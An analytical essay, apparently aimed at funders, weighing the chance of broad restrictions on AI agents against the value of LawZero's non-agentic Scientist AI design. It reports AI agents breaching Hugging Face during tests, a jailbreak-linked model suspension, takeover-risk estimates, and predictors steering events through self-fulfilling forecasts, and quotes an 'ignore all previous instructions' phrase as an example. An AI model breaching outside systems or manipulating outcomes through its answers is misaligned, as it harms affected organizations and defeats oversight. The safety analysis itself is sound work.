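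In payments, a predictor's usefulness depends on who is paying and for what. The person who approves a coffee order knows whether they want coffee, so a predictor adds nothing. A company's treasury department has a harder job because it must keep enough cash in each account without leaving too much idle. Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies expect agents to forecast shortfalls, compare the options and move the money. If a rule required approval for every transfer, the treasurer could keep the agent and approve its proposals. A predictor would supply only the forecast, such as a 4% chance that an account runs short by Friday.

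Companies already have forecasting software that pursues no goals, so the predictor would have to outperform both that software and the supervised agent. Suppose its better forecasts let a company keep $9.9 million in reserve instead of $10 million. At 4% interest, the freed $100,000 would earn $4,000 a year, too little for most treasurers to notice. If 50,000 companies did the same, together they would gain $200 million a year. An unrestricted agent could also use the better forecasts, and much of this gain would therefore exist even without limits on agents.

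In both examples, the supervised agent does most of the work well, so the predictor's advantage in each case is small. But doctors and treasurers make such decisions all the time, and even a slight advantage could justify some research if the cost of building the predictor is spread over enough of them. The advantage must also outweigh the cost of switching, because a hospital that has already trained its staff to supervise an agent will not replace it for an improvement that nobody can see.

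### The probability that matters

More partial restrictions are nearly certain, but that probability should not go directly into the hedging formula, which includes only limits strict enough to change which system people use. A limit can do this by causing people to replace the agent, or by leading the person who approves its actions to consult another system. Most existing limits have done neither.

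| Limit | What it attaches to | What people use under it | Possible role for non-agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway bar | One company and one type of road | Driverless cars on streets, people driving on freeways | Detecting closed lanes, but not driving |
| Utah's acne pilot | Drug list, approval, number of patients | The same AI, with less checking over time | Second opinion for reviewing doctors |
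| US-China military understanding | Approval of major actions | Unknown | Depends on what human involvement means |
| EU oversight duty | Ability to interrupt high-risk systems | The same systems, with someone able to stop them | Warning the supervisor when to intervene |
| China's payment pact | Authorization, amounts, licensed institutions | The same agents within set limits | Checking large numbers of payments |

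Of these restrictions, only California's clearly stopped a system from doing its work, and a predictor could not replace that system because it cannot drive a car. In several of the other cases, a guardrail would be more useful than a predictor, since it could check an agent's actions while the agent stayed in use. China's guidance explicitly encourages companies to develop behavioural guardrails. Partial restrictions may therefore favour LawZero's short-term product over its long-term one.

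Which actions an approval rule covers can determine whether people keep using an agent. An agent might take 200 small steps to complete a task that would take a person three hours. If someone has to approve every step and spends a minute on each, the approvals take three hours and twenty minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. If the rule covers only the five steps that spend money or send something outside the company, the approvals take five minutes.

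A funder can multiply three numbers to estimate the chance that a limit on agents will lead people in one area of work to use a question-answering system instead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a limit will cover the area, a 25% chance that such a limit would be strict enough to make people give up the agent, and a 50% chance that they would then turn to a question-answering system rather than work without AI. The result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. If the research is worth 2 units in that situation, it contributes 0.2 units to the hedging value.

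## How likely a broad restriction is

A broad restriction on autonomous agents is unlikely over the next ten years, but a funder should not treat its probability as zero. A rough estimate is 7%, though reasonable people could defend anything from 2% to 20%. In 2026 the US government forced two leading AI models offline within hours, without a new law, but let them return 18 days later. The following month, AI agents broke into another company's systems. Members of Congress proposed several bills in response, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

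### A chain of four steps

The most discussed path to a broad restriction starts with a crisis and has four steps. First, an event alarms people enough that a government considers acting. Second, the government responds with something binding, so pledges and hearings do not count. Third, the response covers agents across most of their uses, so an order against one company's model would be too narrow. Fourth, it lasts long enough for people to change the systems they use. A year is a sensible minimum, because a hospital laboratory that lost its agent for three weeks would wait for it to come back.

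The probability of the whole path is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Congress may have little chance of passing a strict law in an ordinary year but a good chance after a disaster, so the estimate for the second step should be the chance in the year after the disaster.

Suppose the four steps have probabilities of 60%, 50%, 25% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a 3.75% chance that the whole path occurs, even though no single step looks very unlikely.

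### Why intuition misjudges chains

In an experiment that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%). People seem to start from the odds of a single draw and adjust too little, so they overrate outcomes that need every step to succeed and underrate outcomes that need only one success among many attempts.

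Stories make the first error worse, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, gives an example in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira. In his scenario, an AI incident cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die, after which President Trump meets President Xi to make sure that China stops as well. This is less likely than a pause following some deadly AI incident, because it also requires a blackout on that scale and a pause arranged by the two presidents.

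A broad restriction is plausible even if the blackout seems far-fetched. A president could impose one under existing powers, Congress could pass one, China could act alone, or rules for separate sectors could add up to one. If there were five independent routes with a 3% chance each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14%. The real figure would be lower because the routes are not independent. A single incident could make several of them more likely at once, and a calm decade would make most of them unlikely.

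### The June suspension

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had shared with only a few users because of its hacking abilities. At 1 pm on Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes, according to an Axios report relayed by Demir (2026). They cited a threat to national security but gave no details. Axios' source said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

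At 5:30 pm the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which are rules about who may receive a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

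A reported jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, triggered the controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department lifted them on June 30, and Fable returned to users the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

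The first two steps of the chain thus took one afternoon, and the alarm was over a weakness in a model rather than a disaster. This is good evidence that a binding response can be fast, but much weaker evidence for a broad restriction, because the order covered only two models. The order also didn't last long, partly because the company and the government could work on the problem together. A government would find it harder to declare that agents in general had been fixed.

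Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A law creating that power would therefore have one less opponent among leading developers.

### The Hugging Face breach and the bills that followed

The security test that prompted Tsipursky's proposal also prompted several bills in Congress. Hugging Face announced the breach in mid-July, and on July 21 OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also breached outside organizations during tests. None of these breaches had caused significant damage by mid-September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development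 as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

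The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because that breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. On November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3.

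The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan is now rewriting it. The original would have overridden many state AI laws, but her new outline would keep any that are stricter. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

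The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the three that deals specifically with agents, and the mildest. Its sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security standards for agents within a year. Companies would keep an inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). In mid-September, WLRN still listed the bill as announced but not formally introduced.

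The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Ten days before the June suspension, President Trump signed an order under which developers may let the government examine a model for up to a month before its release. The administration also promoted a safety pledge it called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal answered, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents on September 30, that companies could stop feeling bound. Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for harm their products cause. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them in detail. The senators ended the hearing without agreeing on what to do next.

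None of the three bills would broadly restrict agents as soon as it became law. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would create powers that officials could use later. Under either act, officials could make a binding response to the next incident with just an order, which makes the chain's second step more likely. An order suspending several leading models at once could stop much of the world's agent work, because companies build their agents on a small number of models. Officials would still have to decide to issue such a broad order and keep it in place.

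### The September calls to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition in July asking the government to help pace development.

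A slowdown of this kind would not be a broad restriction. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take longer to test each new model, and customers would keep the agents they already had. The essay matters more because it shows how far opinion has moved. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of those three laboratories would announce a safety pause on all its largest training runs before 2026. Amodei's proposal would not have met that definition, but he heads one of the three laboratories.

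Trump rejected the idea two days later. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### What might move governments further

Voters give politicians some reason to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll shows only that AI has become an election issue, because voters annoyed by a data centre's electricity use may not care about agents. Democrats won both chambers, and members of both parties have formed a House caucus on AI safety that plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail.

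The new majorities are too small to overcome a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against the president. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a broad restriction in the United States would almost certainly need his agreement. The June suspension shows that he may give it when officials see a threat to national security. Most of a ten-year forecast period falls under later presidents, whose views nobody knows.

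Even popular bills move slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. More than four months have passed since the breach, and a serious but nearly harmless incident was evidently not enough to get such legislation through Congress.

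Commercial pressure and rivalry with China both make a strict law less likely. Agents are among the most valuable products of companies whose investors expect rapid growth, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Amodei therefore wants antitrust exemptions so that American companies can slow down together, and he wants China to cooperate. He warned that if the United States held back and China secretly did not, China could become dominant. Trump made a similar point when he said "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

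An agreement between the two countries would remove much of this fear, but they have found it hard to discuss one. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side used the talks to seek an advantage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They returned to the subject in May 2026 because of alarm over Mythos.

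Center thinks China may now be more willing to discuss risks, because more of its researchers take them seriously and its own models have given it confidence. He also warns that Beijing could treat an American slowdown as a chance to sell its models around the world. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes enforceable limits, because it expects rivals would use them to catch up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process that takes at least one to two years and does not end in a single arms-control treaty.

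A serious accident could change these calculations. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people, mostly Americans with a background in foreign policy. More than 80% expected countries' AI rules to remain rather fragmented in 2035. But more than 70% thought a serious accident would make the rules more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have little effect. Coherent rules aren't necessarily strict, but the answers still support the view that a broad restriction after a real disaster is far more likely than the response to the Hugging Face breach would suggest.

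### What forecasters expect

Forecasts exist for several related events, but none matches a broad restriction on agents. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in May and June 2026. Both groups gave a median probability of 50% that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Delaying a single model would count, even if every existing agent stayed in use, but the June suspension did not, because Anthropic had already released the models.

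Some who expected a later date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. If they are right, the 50% figure is even weaker evidence about agents, because a broad restriction would mainly limit use.

The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median strong forecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by that year. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and the public could easily blame either on agents.

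Forecasts about treaties are older or come from fewer people. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 30% chance that both countries would join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2035. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave 25%. A treaty that only monitored development would count, and it might not restrict agents at all.

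Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is much stricter, requiring an enforced halt to training or deploying the most advanced systems above some threshold. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt the halt, or a coalition of some of them must adopt it and commit to enforcing it on the rest. In March 2026 the market stood at 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033, close to Metaculus' figure for a treaty that might only require monitoring. The stricter outcome should usually be much less likely, so Manifold's figure is probably too high, and few people are trading in this play-money market to correct it.

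Two other small Manifold markets cover events before 2027. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* concerns legal orders against those two companies, and *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict* applies to any country.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | How it differs from a broad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | One delayed model counts |
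| Metaculus, August 2025 | US and China both join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Monitoring alone counts |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Enforced international halt to training or deploying frontier AI above a threshold | 23% by end of 2033 | Existing agents could stay in use |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Any country bans or heavily restricts the use of advanced AI | 32% before 2027 | A small country counts |
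| Manifold, June 2026 | A government makes OpenAI or xAI restrict access to a general-purpose model | 40% before 2027 | One model counts |

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a mostly unconvinced company, and Plan E describes a world with almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures measure the danger in each scenario but don't measure how likely governments are to adopt a plan.

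Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on companies. That advice makes most sense if governments may well fail to provide the time that Plans A and B need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose an international halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Even under Plan A, governments might slow the development of new models while leaving today's agents in use.

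### Putting numbers on the chain

The probabilities of 60%, 50%, 25% and 50% are a reasonable starting point for a crisis in the United States over the next ten years. The 60% is higher than the one-in-three chance of a major disaster because a smaller alarm was enough for the government to act in June. The 50% for a binding response is based on a year in which one alarm led to an order and another led only to bills. The 25% is low because officials tend to target particular models, companies or sectors, but it is not lower because they might target agents if agents had caused the disaster. The last 50% is the least certain, since the one relevant American order lasted 18 days but did not follow any deaths.

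Modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the result. Estimates of 40%, 30%, 10% and 30% for the four steps give 0.4%, while estimates of 80%, 70%, 40% and 60% give 13%.

Three other routes to a broad restriction add to the roughly 4% chance of one through an American crisis. China might restrict agents on its own, but this is improbable, perhaps 2%, because it plans to spread them through its economy. An agreement between the two countries might add another 2%, if the chance of a treaty is 25% and one in twelve such treaties would sharply limit agents. There might be a further 2% chance that rules for separate sectors add up to a broad restriction or that Congress passes one without a crisis. The chance that at least one of the four routes leads to a restriction would be just under 10% if they were independent and 4% if they overlapped completely, and the estimate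 of 7% lies between these.

The 2% to 20% range comes from the same calculation. Combining the pessimist's 0.4% for a crisis with 0.5% for each of the other three routes gives the low end of about 2%. For the high end, the 13% figure for a crisis and 4% for each of the other routes give 23% if the routes are independent and somewhat less if they overlap.

In the earlier two-world example, broad restrictions had a probability of 5% and the research brought 34 units of benefit under them, which added 1.7 units to the hedging value. At 7%, the contribution rises to 2.4 units. It would be 0.7 at 2% and 6.8 at 20%, so if two funders disagreed only about the politics, one could still value the same hedge against a broad restriction ten times as highly as the other.

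## Systems that could do agents' work without autonomy

People who lost access to agents because of a restriction could use chat models without tools, narrow scientific and medical models, collections of services that each do one limited job, or Scientist AI. All of these except Scientist AI are available now or need only ordinary engineering. The case for Scientist AI is a detailed theoretical argument that its answers would be more trustworthy. In July 2026, its developers still listed tests of the argument's main assumptions as future work.

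### The fallback

A company could comply with most bans on agents by removing both the tools that let a model search the web, run programs or spend money and the program loop that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step until the task is complete. This would leave a chat model that answers one message at a time.

Staff at the hospital laboratory could still paste research papers into a chat model, ask for a shortlist of drugs and have it draft a test protocol, but they would have to run the searches, order the compounds and type in the results themselves. This would take longer, and mistakes would be harder to correct. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, detect the error and fix it, whereas a chat model needs somebody to run the program and describe what went wrong.

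LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that chat models may also flatter their users, because developers train them to please. If the head of the laboratory mentions high hopes for one drug, the model may rate that drug too highly. The model's internal probabilities don't solve this, because they measure how likely one piece of text is to follow another, not how likely a claim is to be true. If a user asks for a percentage, the model produces that number the same way it produces any other text.

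### Narrow models and bounded services

Scientists already use narrow models that handle one kind of problem. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding prediction as the best-known example, and argue that specialized models might be enough for now because most research stays within one field. Such a model could help the laboratory judge which drugs might attach to a protein involved in scarring, but not whether patients would tolerate them. Narrow knowledge also limits how much harm a model can do, although several narrow agents could still collude.

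*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. A translation service would qualify even if it needed superhuman knowledge. The laboratory could use one service to search the literature, another to predict side effects and a third to draft protocols, with a researcher carrying the results between them.

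Services can be agentic. Sotala's definition includes systems that learn from rewards and pursue a goal for a limited period. If a program, rather than a researcher, passed results between services, the whole collection could become an autonomous agent. Pablo (2022) quotes Drexler as treating agents as one class of product that provides services, rather than as necessary for progress. In a later post, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that this picture fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

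A laboratory without agents could combine chat models, narrow models and services, so Scientist AI has to beat the combination.

### How Scientist AI weighs theories

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories and weights them, and an inference machine uses them to calculate the probability of an answer.

Under Bayes' rule, a theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Simpler theories have higher priors, since each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its prior. These weights form the Bayesian posterior.

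Suppose the laboratory asks how likely a drug is to reduce scarring within twelve weeks, and only two theories are plausible. One is that the drug blocks a signal that triggers cells to make scar tissue, and the other is that it only calms inflammation. The signal theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the inflammation theory's weight. But the laboratory's existing results are eight times as probable under the signal theory as under the inflammation theory, so it ends with twice the weight, or two-thirds of the total. If the drug has a 40% chance of success under the signal theory and 10% under the inflammation theory, the answer is 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10%, or 30%.

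Ordinary training often leaves a network with only one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. A network that learned only the signal theory would output 40%, with no sign that another theory was plausible. Such overconfidence is especially dangerous when the other theory predicts that a dose is toxic.

Real questions involve far more theories than a computer can list, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. The world model can generate artificial examples to train the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page but can generate unlimited practice games. They expect the approximation to improve steadily with more computing power. But the search for theories, which they liken to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, could miss a good one altogether.

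### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, such as "the drug blocks the scarring signal", and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.

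Before training, a process called contextualization separates facts from claims in the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Everything else is recorded as someone's claim, with its source and date. If the manufacturer announced that the drug reduces scarring, the data would state only that the manufacturer announced this. The Predictor would have to estimate the probability that the drug really does reduce scarring.

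The design requires the Explainer to include "the drug reduces scarring" among the possible explanations of the announcement. Another explanation might be that the manufacturer wants to sell the drug. The first claim, if true, also helps explain measurements in mice and reports from doctors with no financial interest in the drug. One fact that accounts for all these records is simpler than a separate motive for each, so the claim becomes more probable. If only the manufacturer's staff report any benefit, the commercial motive becomes more probable instead.

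Contextualization should also lead the Predictor to explain human goals instead of imitating them. If a document contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives only the fact that somebody wrote them. However, Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also assume that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to subjects where the data contain few established facts.

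### Training without rewards for consequences

A predictor could become more accurate by changing the world to match its forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose.

Consequence invariance is meant to remove any incentive to do this. Training compares the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people read an answer. Developers also must not train several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best after release. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and training penalizes it for getting those forecasts wrong but not for causing the effects.

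The 2026 paper turns this idea into a mathematical test of symmetry. For example, a marker might move left or right at random along a line, starting from zero, with each published forecast slightly changing the odds of the next move. A predictor with a hidden goal might use its forecasts to push the marker towards +5. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, and it cannot reliably steer the marker to either. However, a pull towards zero passes the test because it is its own mirror image.

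### The guardrail

Suppose the Predictor has estimated a 30% chance that the lung drug works. Before the laboratory sees this number, a program around the Predictor, called the scaffold, queries it for the probability that a harm specified by the designers will occur if the answer is released, and the probability if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm too much, the laboratory receives "noprediction" instead.

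The harm might be a patient's death from an unsuitable drug, with a probability of 0.10% if the system withholds the answer and 0.11% if the system releases it. Releasing the answer therefore raises the odds of death by about 10%. If the designers allow increases of up to 50%, the laboratory receives its answer of 30%.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by more than 40, and the user would get no prediction.

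This rule assumes that silence is the safe choice. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might need an answer immediately, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound and its conditions

Even with these rules, training might accidentally produce a Predictor that consistently underestimates a particular harm, so that the guardrail lets dangerous answers through. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

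Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. All the Predictors that could result from random starting settings can be grouped by approximate training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share of any group. Whichever group training ends up in, the dangerous share of that group is at most C × R, so the overall probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

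Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If each mistake had a 1% chance and were independent of the others, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. One false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, might cause thousands of these mistakes at once, so R could be far larger than in the example.

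The inequality needs only the first condition in the table below. The others are needed for the bound to be small or to justify trusting a real system. "Ideal probabilities" are those that perfect Bayesian reasoning would derive from the data.

| Condition | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Training increases the dangerous share by no more than a fixed factor, C, and never produces a Predictor that the random start rules out | Assumed, with an informal argument that C is small |
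| The dangerous share, R, is tiny | Mathematical argument that itself needs assumptions; tests could disprove it but not confirm it |
| All training data separate claims from facts | Requirements but no finished algorithm |
| Training error reaches zero only at the ideal probabilities | Some known training methods have this property |
| Nothing in training rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers | Developers can build this in |
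| Training passes the symmetry test | Hard to verify from a system's behaviour |
| Training includes enough questions about the specified harm | Developers can build this in |
| Explicit, audited rules govern the scaffold | Developers can build this in |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results | Assumed |
| The ideal probabilities would themselves keep total harm within the limit | Needs checking for each use |

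The last condition is necessary because small risks add up. A hundred answers that each raise the odds of harm by 1% could together multiply those odds by 2.7. The data must also contain enough information to reveal the danger, since even a system that reasons perfectly cannot predict a side effect if there is no sign of it in the data.

A simpler result does not require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal probabilities, and the system is then safe if the last condition holds. But this result does not guarantee safety if training stops earlier, as it must for any real Predictor.

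The bound covers only harm from the Predictor's own hidden tendencies, not ordinary errors, deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written questions, or interactions among several Predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Might goals emerge anyway?

In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a commenter argued that the line between predicting and acting is only a matter of labels, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its ratings as moves. This is a good objection to calling a model safe merely because it is a classifier. But the 2026 argument is about how the Predictor is trained, and it allows for people building agents around it. If they do, the goal is in the surrounding program, where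 an inspector can look for it.

A goal that develops inside the network is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or cause the Predictor to underestimate harm across many related questions. Training penalizes such errors, and the safety bound limits how likely they are to persist. They concede that a network might contain information it cannot express in words, and that the Explainer would miss it. Their reply therefore depends heavily on C and R, which nobody can compute directly in practice.

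### Can a predictor allow for its own influence?

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of collapse if depositors stay calm. If the Predictor publishes 5%, they stay calm and the forecast is right. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, the chance of collapse rises to 90%, and that forecast is right too. Accuracy alone therefore gives no basis for choosing the harmless forecast.

The 2025 paper suggests asking the Predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the Predictor's influence, but the forecast may be wrong once people do see it. In the 2026 version, the scaffold queries the Predictor about what would happen after each possible answer and searches for one that would remain correct once published. If several would, it chooses by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Auditors can inspect this rule, but somebody still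 has to write a good one. The method also requires predicting the effects of answers never given, which Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge is an open problem.

### Can it learn causes without acting?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system cannot work out what causes what without taking actions or making assumptions about causes. For example, patients who take a drug may recover more often because they were healthier to begin with. One commenter replied that simple assumptions help, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Another answered that such a system would only index human knowledge, not do science.

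The 2025 paper offers a stronger reply: people can do the experiments. Scientist AI would estimate which experiment would best distinguish between the leading theories. For the lung drug, it might suggest testing the drug on mice that lack the scarring signal. The drug should not help these mice if it works by blocking that signal, but it should help them as much as other mice if it works by calming inflammation. The laboratory would run the experiment and add the results to the data.

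This would probably be slower than letting an agent run the experiments, and the LessWrong post predicts that Bengio's team will always lag behind laboratories that let their AI explore. The lag would matter less under a restriction, because laboratories that obeyed the law could not use such agents either.

### Can Bayesian methods match large neural networks?

Scientist AI would use large neural networks, as chat models do, but would train them differently. Chat models learn directly from text, while Scientist AI would learn to explain the text and then use its explanations to make predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that methods with an explicit world model have done best in games and simulations, where programmers supply the rules, and have generally been less successful where the system must learn the rules itself.

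Their 2026 paper argues that the new approach need not be less capable. Contextualized data add information about sources to the original text without removing anything, so a Predictor with the same data and computing power as a language model could, in principle, recover the model's next-word predictions. This shows that a Predictor could represent the same knowledge, but not that training it to do so would cost about the same. The full design also starts from random settings instead of an existing language model, so it cannot inherit the abilities that companies have already paid to develop.

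### What experiments have shown

Researchers have tested some of the underlying methods on small problems. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which neural networks learned to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their Bayesian probabilities. Each theory covered a single subject and was short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate. Other researchers have used a related method to train language models to generate chains of reasoning.

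The 2026 paper contains proofs and arguments but no experiments. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The experiment may help researchers find out whether models can tell when they are in training, but it does not test the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

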